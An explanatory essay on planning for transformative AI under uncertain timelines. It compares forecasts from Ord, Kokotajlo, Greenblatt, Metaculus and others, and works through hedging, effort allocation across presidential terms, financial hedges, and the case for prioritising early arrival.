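# Planning for a major event whose date is unknown: hedging, unhedged bets and AI timelines

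## What a forecast of a date says, and where AI forecasts stand

Planners often have to prepare for a large event without knowing when it will come, as a city on a fault line does for an earthquake or a health ministry for the next pandemic. Researchers, funders and officials now face the same problem with transformative AI, meaning AI able to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. It may arrive within a couple of years, in the second half of the century, or never. People who accept this uncertainty disagree about how to plan for it. Some would spread effort over the whole range of dates, some would concentrate on early arrival, when the world would be least ready, and others look for plans that do not depend on a date.

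Each of these positions starts from a forecast of when the event will happen, which people who work on AI call a timeline. A timeline here is a probability distribution over possible dates, though it is easy to misread as a prediction of a single year.

### An everyday case

A landlord tells his tenant that he means to sell the building one day, and she knows she will have to leave when he does. He may find a buyer next month or put it off for ten years. If she thinks it through, she ends up with a timeline, which is a set of rough chances rather than a single date: a one in ten chance that she has to move within three months, an even chance within two years, and a one in ten chance that she is still there after fifteen years.

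She can list the known risks that could shift the date, such as interest rates, the landlord's health, or a buyer who wants to keep the tenants. She can put a rough number on each, even though she cannot say how any of them will turn out. An unknown unknown is a factor she has not thought of that would change her forecast. She cannot give an example, because once she names a factor it becomes a known risk. She can still allow for such factors by spreading her probabilities over a wider range of dates than her list alone would justify.

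Suppose she expects to stay about two years. A hedge is money or effort set aside to help her if her main expectation about the date is wrong, such as a deposit for the next flat kept in the bank. An unhedged bet is a plan that works only if the event comes near one date, with nothing set aside for other dates. She makes one if she signs a lease in another town from June because of a rumour, or if she puts all her savings into a new kitchen that is worth the money only if the sale is a decade off. Betting on a late date looks more like ordinary life, but it can be as reckless as betting on an early one.

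### Why the curve leans to the right

F(t) is the probability that the event has happened by date t. It starts at zero today and rises towards one, or towards a lower value if the event may never happen. The median is the date at which F reaches 0.5. The 80% interval runs from the date at which F reaches 0.1 to the date it reaches 0.9. The mode is the most likely date, where F rises most steeply.

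Probability distributions for AI timelines are skewed towards later dates. An event that has not happened yet cannot come before today, but it has no latest possible date. Any of the many steps leading to it can stall, and none can take less than zero time. The most likely date (the mode) therefore comes early, the median falls some way after it, and a long thin tail runs into later decades. The interval also stretches further on the late side. The average date is almost useless as a summary, because even a small chance that the event never happens makes it infinite.

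AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular AI timelines, expects a year of new evidence to narrow its forecasts on average. But its forecasters point out that, because of this lean, evidence for a later date can leave them less sure than before. Such evidence moves probability into the tail, where it is spread over more years. They also expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow in later years, so the same amount of remaining progress would take more calendar time.

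### Reading one forecast

In March 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, examined a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario and is a leading figure among people who expect AI soon. Kokotajlo was forecasting the arrival of an AI that at least equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Kokotajlo's curve peaks in 2028, making that the most likely year for the event, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have happened by then. On his numbers, it is nearly three times as likely to come later. Someone told only the most likely year would probably conclude, wrongly, that he expects the event in 2028.

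Kokotajlo's median is 2030, which was four years away when Ord wrote. Ord objects to this number because almost everyone would take "four years" to mean roughly three to five, while Kokotajlo also gives a 10% chance of arrival within about one year and a 10% chance of arrival more than twenty-five years away.

The 80% interval, from 2027 to some point after 2050, fixes that problem but doesn't show how the probability is spread within it. About 40% of the probability falls in the three or so years between 2027 and the median, with another 40% spread over more than twenty years after that. A planner who knew only the two end points might aim for the middle of the range, in the late 2030s, by which time Kokotajlo thinks the event will very probably have happened. The interval also leaves out, by definition, one case in five.

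Ord then divided the same curve by US presidential term. The current term, which ends in January 2029, gets 28%, the next 35%, the one after that 13%, and all later terms together 24%. The most likely year falls in the current term, but the most likely term is the next one, because the current term had less than three years left in March 2026 and Kokotajlo put little probability on the first of them. The "most likely date" therefore depends on the length of the periods being compared. An official who planned only for the next term would have a plan for 35% of cases. In another 28%, the event would come before that term began.

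In his Forethought essay, Ord imagines a policy maker who hears all this and replies that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks that is a pretty good summary, though he concedes that it leaves out some of the information in the curve. It leaves out a good deal, because a 63% chance before January 2033 is a strong claim, and anyone who believed it would act differently from someone with no idea.

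### Where the forecasts stand

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from April, has since moved Kokotajlo's own median for this threshold about a year and a half earlier. By August, according to a reader's comment under the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median was less than two and a half years away, so early 2029 at the latest.

The group also forecasts an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone was mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. The August forecasts from AI Futures Project are slightly earlier again and include the first set from a third member, Brendan Halstead.

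Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, focuses mostly on the automation of AI research. Commenting on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), he put the chance of full automation at 25% by about mid-2028 and 50% by about early 2031. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) sets out his views at more length and uses "parity" as its measure. AI has reached parity in a field when an employer would do better to fire every human working in it than to go back to the AI of 2020.

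Forecasts that pool the views of many people also differ widely. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) in April and May. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, pools estimates from roughly 1,900 people on its question about the first "general AI system".

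| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Halstead, AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder, if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research, April 2026 | Parity in AI research and development at the leading company | 30% by the end of 2028, median early 2031 |
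| Metaculus, October 2026 | One system that passes a set of tests, including a long Turing test and a robotics task | Median November 2030, middle half from March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Ord, Forethought, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most panel members agree that AI outdoes strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, middle half from 2039 to 2065 |
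| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

The medians run from 2028 to 2050, but the curves behind them overlap heavily. Ord, whose median is 2038, gives a one in ten chance that transformative AI comes by about 2029. Kokotajlo's March curve left at least a one in ten chance for dates after 2050, the year of the experts' median. Ord thinks much of the public quarrel between short and long timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same curve. Some are talking about what could happen in a few years and would matter enormously, while others are talking about what is more likely than not.

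In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) estimated in July that the year's evidence had shortened his timeline by about a year, and he found fully automated AI research in 2028 plausible. He still saw a real chance of slower progress lasting into the mid-2030s, for four reasons. Nobody knows how wide a range of skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without help. Present models may lack some essential ability, such as learning from few examples or having original insights, that current training does not easily produce. Training on work that a computer can check automatically, like coding, may not carry over to messier work. And a shortage of computing power might hold back progress even at a company that has automated all its researchers.

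These are known risks in the tenant's sense. Wiblin can name them, and a modeller can try to put numbers on them. Halstead's entry in the table also makes some allowance for unknown ones. The group's mathematical model gave him 70% for an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%, in part for unknown unknowns, which he thinks should push the median later. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives a small example of such a factor. Until recently the model left out the time a company needs to retrain its AI after finding a better algorithm, because its builders had not thought of it. They say there may be more omissions like this.

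### Why the medians are hard to compare

Each row of the table is a forecast for a different question, and the choice of question can move a date by years. In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt forecasts two milestones from the same evidence. His median for parity in AI research is early 2031. His median for parity in everything needed to maintain and improve the AI supply chain and to win wars, including mining, manufacturing and construction, is late 2034. Ajeya Cotra, from whom he took the notion of parity, gives early 2030 and mid-2032 for two comparable milestones. Greenblatt's two dates are nearly four years apart, whereas he and Cotra differ by about a year on AI research.

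Smaller changes of wording also matter. Greenblatt gives a 30% chance of research parity by the end of 2028 but about 26% for full automation, by which he means that firing all the humans would slow the work by only about 5%. His median was early 2031 in both the comment and the essay, but in the comment it was for full automation and in the essay it was for research parity. He had moved his forecast slightly later in between, which a reader who recorded only the date would miss.

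Some thresholds concern what an AI can do, and others concern its effects on the world. The Forecasting Research Institute asks when a majority of its panel will agree that the AI in question exists, which could be later than when it first exists. The Metaculus threshold combines four criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, gives one of them as a two-hour conversation, with images and audio files, against judges who are trying to identify the machine. Longterm Wiki lists the others as two written benchmarks and the robotic skill to assemble a model car. An AI that had taken over all AI research but lacked that robotic skill would not meet the threshold.

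Forecasters who share a definition can still interpret it differently. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model to forecast the same milestone, Automated Coder, but their medians in April differed by two years. According to a breakdown from AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo thinks an AI could meet the definition with a lower success rate than Lifland thinks it needs, and by taking over shorter tasks.

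Forecasts can also mislead because people tend to leave out the conditions when they repeat the number. The experts' median of 2050 assumes that the event comes before 2100, which they think is 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the chance by 2065 is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. The unconditional median is therefore about 2057 if the probability builds up evenly between those years. This estimate is rough because it multiplies medians from two separate questions. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if progress went as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. That is a reasonable thing to forecast, but it gives an earlier date than one should expect if a slowdown is possible. Wiblin notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they want the means to carry out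 a coordinated pause. Greenblatt's numbers account for ordinary regulation but mostly leave out anything more aggressive.

The ranges are not directly comparable either. Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute report the middle 50% of the distribution, while Ord reports the middle 80%. For the same forecast, the middle 50% is always narrower, so at a glance the first two forecasts in the table seem more confident than they are.

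A subtler mistake is to estimate the time between two milestones by subtracting one median date from the other. Suppose the first milestone takes one year with probability 0.6 and ten years with probability 0.4, and the second then takes a further one or ten years with the same odds, independently. The median wait for the first is one year. Both stages take one year only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so the median wait for the second is eleven years. Subtracting the medians gives a gap of ten years, but the median gap is one year. Greenblatt warns of this effect in his own forecasts. His medians for research parity and for an AI that outdoes top experts are about three and a half years apart, but his median for the time between the two, given that parity comes before 2035, is about 1.75 years. The difference is partly because he expects the second milestone to follow faster if the first comes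 early. Plans that rely on the interval, say to test the first systems before stronger ones arrive, should assume about half the time found by subtracting the published medians.

Differences in definition explain only part of the spread among forecasts. Ord reproduces three forecasts from 2023, by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. All three use the same threshold, AI able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Their curves have the same shape, stretched by different amounts, and the medians are far apart. (Kokotajlo has since moved later on that question and Erdil earlier.) Differences in wording also don't fully explain the widest gap among the 2026 forecasts, which is between Kokotajlo and the Forecasting Research Institute. Kokotajlo's threshold requires more skill, since AI must match the top experts, while the institute's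 requires AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional on nine tasks in ten. Yet his date is some twenty years earlier. The institute's limit on cost and its requirement for agreement could account for a few of those years, and Kokotajlo's assumption that nothing slows progress down could account for some more. The rest of the gap is disagreement about how AI will develop.

The most useful threshold for a planner is the point by which the work must have produced its benefits, which is why Ord chose a rather vague one. A precise test, such as the one based on 99% of remote jobs, is easier to verify, but its date may depend on the last few jobs, which people might reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons. The planner would still have to work out how that date relates to when preparations stop being useful.

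## The case for spreading effort over the whole range of dates

Because the forecasts are so wide, Ord recommends preparing for the whole range of dates. His Forethought essay begins by describing two mistakes that he finds all too common in the policy world.

One mistake is to pick whichever date is convenient. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside his town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The experts also find it credible that the volcano will stay quiet, so the mayor carries on as if it will. Nobody can prove him wrong, but he has left the town exposed to a 20% chance of disaster.

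The other mistake is to wait until the experts agree. Waiting makes sense if the answer will come early enough to act on. How early that is depends on a project's lead time, the time between starting it and its first useful effect. If a treaty takes six years to negotiate, a government that waits for certainty must have it six years before the event. Ord expects the uncertainty about AI to last until the event is almost here, when only the crudest responses will still be possible.

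Ord returned to the volcano in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a podcast interview from August 2026. This time some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. One year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if evacuation is all it prepares for and the volcano stays quiet for a decade, it will have wasted ten years in which it could have built the earthworks. The town should do both. (The evacuation plan would still be useful in ten years, while half-built earthworks do nothing next year. People who favour concentrating on early dates make much of this asymmetry.)

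Ord wants somewhat more effort on early arrival than the probabilities alone would justify, because that is when the world would be least prepared. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do far too little of it. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk do too much, and may have gone past hedging into an unhedged bet on early dates, though he admits he cannot see everything they are working on. A reader who commented on the Forethought essay disagreed, arguing that much research on problems other than alignment implicitly assumes a late date, and that too few people work on slowing AI down, which is what would help most if it is coming soon.

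Late dates also call for different work from early ones. If transformative AI comes in 2028, the American president and the leading companies will probably be the same as now. By 2035, Ord points out, export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry, China may have invaded Taiwan, and mass unemployment may have made voters eager to slow AI down. He therefore advises people who plan for late dates to consider ideas that would be hopeless today and to spend less time on the news. He also warns them against trading their principles for favour with whoever is in charge now. Other risks also change with time. According to *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, severe damage from climate change within ten years would probably come from unforeseen feedback effects rather than the slow build-up of industrial emissions.

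### What a five-year project loses

Ord's main example of a long project is a book. He allows about five years for it, which covers planning, a publishing deal, the writing, a year at the publisher and another year or so to have enough effect on the world. He puts the chance of transformative AI within those five years at about one in five, and if it comes first he counts the book as worthless. Write V for what the book would be worth if there were no deadline, and F(5) for the probability that the event happens within five years. Then:

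expected value = V × (1 − F(5)) = V × 0.8

The book keeps 80% of its value, so it is still a better choice than a quick project worth S if V is more than 1.25 times S. A shorter timeline raises the bar, but perhaps by less than expected. Greenblatt gives an even chance of fully automated AI research within about five years. If that event were the deadline, the book would keep half its value and would have to be worth twice as much as the quick project.

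Ord thinks the gap between a person's best and second-best options is often larger than this. In the interview he describes long projects that have ten times the effect of anything the same person could do quickly. One of his examples is Giving What We Can, which he and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched in 2009 and whose members pledge part of their income to charity. About five years after he first had the idea, dozens of people were working on it with him, and after seventeen years it has more than 10,000 members. Another example is the field of AI governance. Ten years ago, when Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field, Ord had to ask him what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

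However, Ord chose these examples knowing that they had succeeded, and most new organisations do not grow a thousandfold. The calculation should use the average multiplier over all the attempts a person might make, including the ones that fail.

The 20% discount is also too small for projects whose benefits build up slowly. A book that takes five years to find its first readers may do most of its good in years six to fifteen, and the event could come before those years are over. Ord's median date is about twelve years away, so on his curve a benefit that arrives in year twelve loses half its expected value. If a new organisation needed seventeen years to reach its full size, the event would more likely than not come first.

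Ord also mentions a further discount. Fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than will later, so an hour of direct work may achieve more today. If this triples the quick project's value, the book has to be worth 3.75 times the project's original value to match it (3 ÷ 0.8). Allowing for both discounts, Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should stick with it about half the time.

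### Dividing effort between periods

A funder with many projects has to decide how much to give to each period. Let p be the probability that the event falls in a given period, and let x be the share of effort aimed at that period. L is the leverage, the good that one unit of effort does if the event comes then. The return f(x) measures how much a share of x achieves. The funder looks for shares that add up to 1 and make this total as large as possible:

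sum over all periods of p × L × f(x)

We take the probabilities from Kokotajlo's March forecast, grouped by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later terms. For simplicity, we assume leverage is the same in every period (L = 1) and work aimed at one period is useless in any other.

Suppose first that returns are linear, so f(x) = x and the thousandth hour of work does as much good as the first. Each unit of effort is worth 0.28 in the current term and 0.35 in the next, the highest value of any period. The funder should therefore put everything into the next term, for a score of 0.35.

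If returns diminish so that f(x) is the square root of x, four times the effort achieves only twice as much. A little extra effort in a period is then worth p/(2√x) per unit. The funder can gain by moving effort to periods where this figure is higher, so the best split makes it equal everywhere, which happens when each share is proportional to the square of the period's probability. The four squares are 0.0784, 0.1225, 0.0169 and 0.0576, and dividing each by their total of 0.2754 gives shares of about 28.5%, 44.5%, 6.1% and 20.9%. The score is the square root of 0.2754, or about 0.525, which is 50% more than the 0.35 from putting all the effort into the most likely period.

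| How the funder splits the effort | Score with square-root returns | Score with linear returns | Square-root result if the event falls in the worst period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the next term | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0 |
| Best split for square-root returns (28.5 / 44.5 / 6.1 / 20.9) | 0.525 | 0.294 | 0.25 |
| In proportion to the probabilities (28 / 35 / 13 / 24) | 0.520 | 0.275 | 0.36 |
| A quarter to each period | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.50 |

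With square-root returns, the three ways of spreading score within 5% of each other. A funder who spreads but gets the proportions somewhat wrong loses very little, while one who doesn't spread at all loses a third. This helps because nobody knows the probabilities to within a few points.

How quickly returns diminish matters much more. If f(x) is x to the power 0.8, so that doubling the effort achieves 74% more, the best split puts 67% into the next term and scores 0.379, only 8% better than putting everything there. The argument for spreading is therefore only as strong as the argument that extra work on one period soon becomes less useful. That is plausible for a mature field, where the best ideas and people have already gone into the obvious projects, but less so for a small one. For example, if a research group needs ten people before it can do anything, a funder who can pay for only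 ten would achieve nothing by dividing them between four groups.

Leverage also changes the split. If effort aimed at the current term does twice as much good as effort aimed elsewhere, the best split under square-root returns becomes about 61%, 24%, 3% and 11%. This gives early arrival the extra weight that Ord recommends and more than doubles the current term's share, but it leaves almost 40% of the effort for later dates. Under linear returns, all the effort would move to the current term as soon as leverage there was 1.25 times as high as in the next. Whether leverage is higher at early dates is disputed, and *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* sets out considerations on both sides.

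### Effort that can wait

This calculation assumes that the funder spends everything today. A real funder will probably have more money in 2029 and can use it to prepare for later dates if the event hasn't happened by then. But only today's money can help prepare for an event during the current term.

Suppose a second budget, as large as the first, arrives in January 2029. Under square-root returns, the best split still gives 28.5% of the total to the current term. The total is now twice today's budget, so this share equals 57% of today's budget. If the second budget is two and a half times the first, practically all of today's budget should go to the current term, even though the term's probability and leverage haven't changed.

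Cotton-Barratt (2015) made a general version of this argument in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He argued that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work earlier and on risks that might come early, because nobody knows when the risks will come, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will work on the risks in future. His main application was AI. He wrote in the summary that there may be too little investment in scenarios where AI comes soon, even though he considered them relatively unlikely, because there will be no time to address them later.

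So a 24% chance, or even a 50% chance, that AI arrives late does not by itself justify working today on projects that matter only in that case. A technical study that takes a year and matters only if AI arrives in the 2040s can wait until the 2030s. The case for starting now is much better for projects that would not be ready in time if they began in 2029. Most of the examples on Ord's list are like this: founding a research field, building a movement, training students, or rising through a government department to a senior post.

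Some of these projects also help create the resources that will be available later. Cotton-Barratt's argument assumes that more people will work on the problem in future, but someone has to recruit and train them first. If everyone took his advice to the extreme and prepared only for the event happening in the next two years, the growth that justified the advice might not happen.

### Caution and regret

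The argument so far is that spreading effort does more good on average. People also hedge for other reasons, which can lead to different plans.

The most familiar reason to hedge is to make the result less variable. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a farmer who expects to harvest 100 bushels of wheat and has costs of $550. The price could be anywhere from $4 to $8 a bushel. At $6 she makes $50, but at $4 she loses $150. She can protect herself with a bet that pays out when wheat is cheap. The trader on the other side wants a profit, so on average the hedge costs her money. She may still want it, because a loss of $150 could ruin her.

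The table shows how this kind of caution affects the average result. A funder who stakes everything on the next term has a 65% chance of achieving nothing. Under square-root returns, the best split removes that danger and also raises the average, so a cautious funder and an ambitious one would choose much the same plan. A very cautious funder could give a quarter to each period, which guarantees a result of 0.5 whenever the event comes and lowers the average only from 0.525 to 0.5. Under linear returns, the same even split guarantees only 0.25, while staking everything on the most likely period would average 0.35. A family with one house might accept a lower average in exchange for certainty. A charity that counts every life equally has less reason to, because it values an even chance of saving 200 lives as much as saving 100 for certain.

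*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) lists fourteen mistakes that Ord sees people make about timelines. The thirteenth is choosing the plan that minimises regret over the one that does the most good. In the interview, Ord imagines that transformative AI arrives after he has spent three and a half years on his next book, while the publisher is typesetting it. He would feel terrible, but he thinks people give that feeling too much weight when they plan, and that the chance of feeling "like a chump" is no reason to turn down a project with a higher expected value.

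Ord adds that no textbook on rationality tells people to decide this way, which is a little too strong. Decision theorists have a rule called minimax regret, which they usually apply when nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes. The planner works out how far each option could fall short of the best alternative, then picks the option whose worst shortfall is smallest. In the four-period model with square-root returns, the rule gives each period a quarter of the effort because it treats a 35% chance the same as a 13% chance, which is a serious flaw when forecasts exist.

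Minimax regret can, however, favour the book over the safer quick project. Suppose the quick project is worth 1 whenever AI comes, and the book is worth 3 if AI comes late and nothing if it comes early. Someone who writes the book can regret at most 1, the value of the quick project she gave up. Someone who takes the quick project can regret as much as 2, the extra value she would have got from the book. Minimax regret therefore favours the book, as does expected value (2.4 against 1). The two rules disagree only when the book is a smaller improvement. If it is worth 1.5 when AI comes late, minimax regret favours the quick project (a greatest regret of 0.5, against 1 for the book), while expected value still favours the book (1.2 against 1).

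The error Ord describes therefore seems to be giving too much weight to some regrets and too little to others. An abandoned manuscript is easy to picture, and the writer would know exactly what she had lost. People are less likely to regret a book they never began, or a treaty that failed because no one had laid the groundwork, although the loss may be greater.

### Why each person can choose one date

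A community can spread its effort over many dates without each person dividing her time between preparing for 2028 and preparing for 2040. At the end of the interview, Wiblin asked Ord whether people should look for work that is useful at many dates or whether different people should work towards different dates. Ord said it was much more the second. He made an exception for governments, which may have to cover every date themselves.

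This follows from the model, in which returns diminish with the total effort that everyone puts into a period. One person among a thousand hardly changes that total, so the returns to her own work are close to linear. She therefore does best by putting all her time into the period where a little more work is worth most, given what everyone else is doing.

Suppose the community has put 50% of its effort into the current term, 40% into the next, and 5% each into the third and fourth periods. With the same probabilities, equal leverage and square-root returns, an extra unit of work is worth about 0.20 in the current term, 0.28 in the next, 0.29 in the third period and 0.54 in the fourth. A newcomer who is equally good at everything would do 2.7 times as much good by preparing for the fourth period as for the current term, provided the work has to start now. If leverage in the current term is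 twice as high, the ratio falls to about 1.4, and a newcomer who is one and a half times as good at short-term work should choose that work.

Differences between people are often larger than this. Greenblatt thinks that most people should focus on early dates. Ord replies that Greenblatt himself should carry on as he is. But someone with an even chance of reaching a senior government post in AI policy by 2035 should not drop that plan because AI might arrive first. On Ord's curve, the chance that AI arrives by then is between 20% and 50%, so the plan keeps more than half its value.

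When people specialise, too many may choose the same period without any individual being able to see it. If a thousand newcomers all made the calculation above, too many would prepare for the last period. If everyone heeded the same warnings about early AI, too many could prepare for the earliest one. Ord would like some people to monitor the whole portfolio and steer those with equally good options towards whatever is missing. Funders and career advisers are in the best position to do this, but they would first need to know who is working on what, which Ord says is hard to find out.

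### Hedging with money

Investors can also hedge against a date by holding assets whose price depends on when the event comes. Two groups that take early AI seriously have drawn opposite conclusions about which assets to buy.

Some donors favour mission hedging, which means holding assets that gain value when the donor's cause needs more money. A climate charity might buy shares in an oil company, because the charity will have the most work to do if the world keeps burning oil. *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* gives an example in which an ordinary investor puts 10% of her money into ExxonMobil and a mission hedger puts in 19%, so the extra 9% is the hedge. A donor hedging against AI coming soon would hold more AI shares than an ordinary investor, so as to be richer if it does.

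This can help even if the shares' expected return is no higher than that of cash. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI comes soon, in which case AI shares triple, and that otherwise they lose two thirds of their value. On average they return exactly what cash does (0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × ⅓ = 1). Suppose also that the good a donor does grows with the square root of her money. If she thinks money is equally useful in both cases, she should buy no shares. If money does twice as much good when AI comes soon, she should put about 64% of her fund into them. She then has 2.3 times her original money if AI comes soon and 0.57 times if it doesn't. Her expected wealth is the same as if she had kept cash, but the expected good she does is about 6% higher.

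Her wealth has become more variable, the opposite of what the farmer wanted. The strategy also works only if she can sell in time. Shares in a private company that she cannot sell until after the event would not help her cause, however high their price on paper.

*Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* describes a couple who did the opposite. In 2025 the author and their spouse sold their stake in OpenAI, partly because of their views about the company but mostly because of what the author calls survival-weighting. Money would be no use to them if the world ended, so they gave that outcome no weight and invested for the others. The author thinks an AI race may well end in disaster, so if the couple are alive to enjoy their money in 2040, AI has probably developed in some other way and OpenAI shares have probably become worthless. The author also planted two avocado trees, which take about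 ten years to bear fruit.

Both strategies weight each possible future by its probability and by how useful money would be in it. The donor wants money before the event, to influence how it goes, while the couple want it afterwards, to live on. For an investor who expects to survive the event but lose out, the same weighting again favours buying. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models people who hold AI stocks as protection against an AI singularity that displaces their consumption. If many investors already buy AI stocks for this reason, a donor who does the same will probably pay more than in the example above.

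Planning for only one of these futures is risky, even for people who are confident about it. In a comment under the LessWrong post, its author says that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, offers its staff no retirement plan. An employee with no other savings is then making an unhedged bet on an early date. The author doesn't think this is crazy, because by retirement age the staff might be dead or might not need the money.

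Financial hedges cannot protect against some futures. A bet that pays out if AI destroys civilisation is worthless to the winner, and a person who borrows money expecting the world to end may be unable to repay it if the world doesn't end. The only protection against AI destroying civilisation is to make that less likely.

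## The case for concentrating on early arrival

People who try to prevent a disaster of that kind still have to choose which dates to prepare for. Greenblatt replied to Ord's essay that most of them should prepare for early ones. (By "most people" he means most of the available talent, so an excellent researcher counts for more than an average one.)

Greenblatt accepts a wide distribution over dates and agrees with many of Ord's points, but they disagree about leverage and transfer. Greenblatt thinks effort has more leverage, meaning it does more good, if AI comes early. Transfer is the share of a project's value that survives if AI comes at a different time from the one the project was aimed at. He thinks work aimed at an early date usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late date often does little if AI comes early. If he is right about both, someone can believe AI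 will probably come late and still do best to prepare for it coming early.

### Why effort might do more good if AI comes early

Neglectedness is the most familiar reason. If AI takes over AI research in 2028, the people who work on safety now, plus whoever joins them in the next two years, will have done nearly all the work that gets done in time. If it happens in 2045, governments, companies and a much larger research field will have had two decades to contribute. With diminishing returns, one more person adds more if it happens early.

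Early AI would also arrive in a world much like the present one, so a plan made now has a fair chance of fitting it, while someone preparing for 2045 has to guess what the world will be like. Ord makes the same observation and uses it to work out what plans for late arrival should look like, whereas Greenblatt takes it as a reason to expect that more of those plans won't fit.

Greenblatt adds that people think better about things that are close and concrete, and avoid some biases. That is plausible, since a researcher who needs a safeguard to work at a particular company next year will soon find out if it doesn't. But he offers no measurement of the effect, so it is hard to know how much weight it deserves. Ord told Wiblin (2026) that work on short timelines is indeed more concrete and more neglected, but he rejects blanket advice to work only on projects that pay off within a year or two.

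Finally, Greenblatt thinks AI is more dangerous if it arrives early, and that most kinds of work achieve more when the danger is greater. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% if AI comes early and 10% if it comes late. A project that cuts the odds of catastrophe by a tenth in either case would lower the risk by 2.5 percentage points (to 37.5%) in the early case and 0.9 points (to 9.1%) in the late one, so it would do almost three times as much good if AI came early.

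For someone very pessimistic, the comparison favors preparing for late arrival. If the risk is 95% when AI comes early and 60% when it comes late, the same project reduces the risk by about half a percentage point in the early case and 2.6 points in the late one, because a bad outcome is almost certain in the early case whatever anyone does. Greenblatt acknowledges that this part of his argument depends on his views about risk and about which interventions work best. Two people with identical timelines could therefore disagree about which dates to prepare for because one thinks the risk is much higher.

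High leverage would not matter if early arrival were very unlikely. Greenblatt gives an even chance of fully automated AI research within about five years and thinks this is high enough to matter, though he concedes that there is no consensus and that the arguments are not clear-cut. His numbers are close to his own view before adjusting for what other experts think, because if everyone published adjusted numbers and then adjusted towards each other's, the same opinion would be counted several times. Adjusting would make his distribution a bit wider and its median later, but it would also raise the probability of the very earliest dates, so he doesn't think it changes much.

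### How much value early-aimed work has to keep

A small example shows how useful early-aimed work must be if AI comes late for the argument to hold. Suppose AI has a 25% chance of coming early and a 75% chance of coming late. Suppose also that leverage is the same in both cases, returns are linear, and late-aimed work is useless if AI comes early. Let t be the good that early-aimed work does if AI comes late, as a share of the good that late-aimed work would do.

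value of early-aimed work = 0.25 + 0.75t

value of late-aimed work = 0.75

Early-aimed work wins if t is more than two thirds. If leverage is 1.5 times as high when AI comes early, the value of early-aimed work rises to 0.375 + 0.75t, and it wins if t is more than a half. With p for the chance of early arrival and L for early leverage divided by late leverage, the general condition is:

t > 1 − pL / (1 − p)

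The table shows the smallest share of its value that early-aimed work must keep if AI comes late to do at least as well as late-aimed work overall. Where the entry is 0%, early-aimed work does at least as well even if it is worthless in that case.

| Chance that AI comes early | Equal leverage | Early leverage 1.5 times as high | Early leverage 3 times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 82% | 74% | 47% |
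| 25% | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| 30% | 57% | 36% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Forecasters can change their probabilities enough within a few months to move the bar a long way. In his April essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt raised his chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. With equal leverage, that revision alone lowers the bar from 82% to about 60%. He called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning they shift when he thinks about them again.

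The bar also depends on where the planner draws the line between early and late. If "early" means within five years, Greenblatt gives early arrival a 50% probability, and work aimed at it needs no transfer at all. But a five-year period includes very different situations, and a project designed for arrival next year may not suit arrival in the fourth year, so some of the transfer problem remains within the early period.

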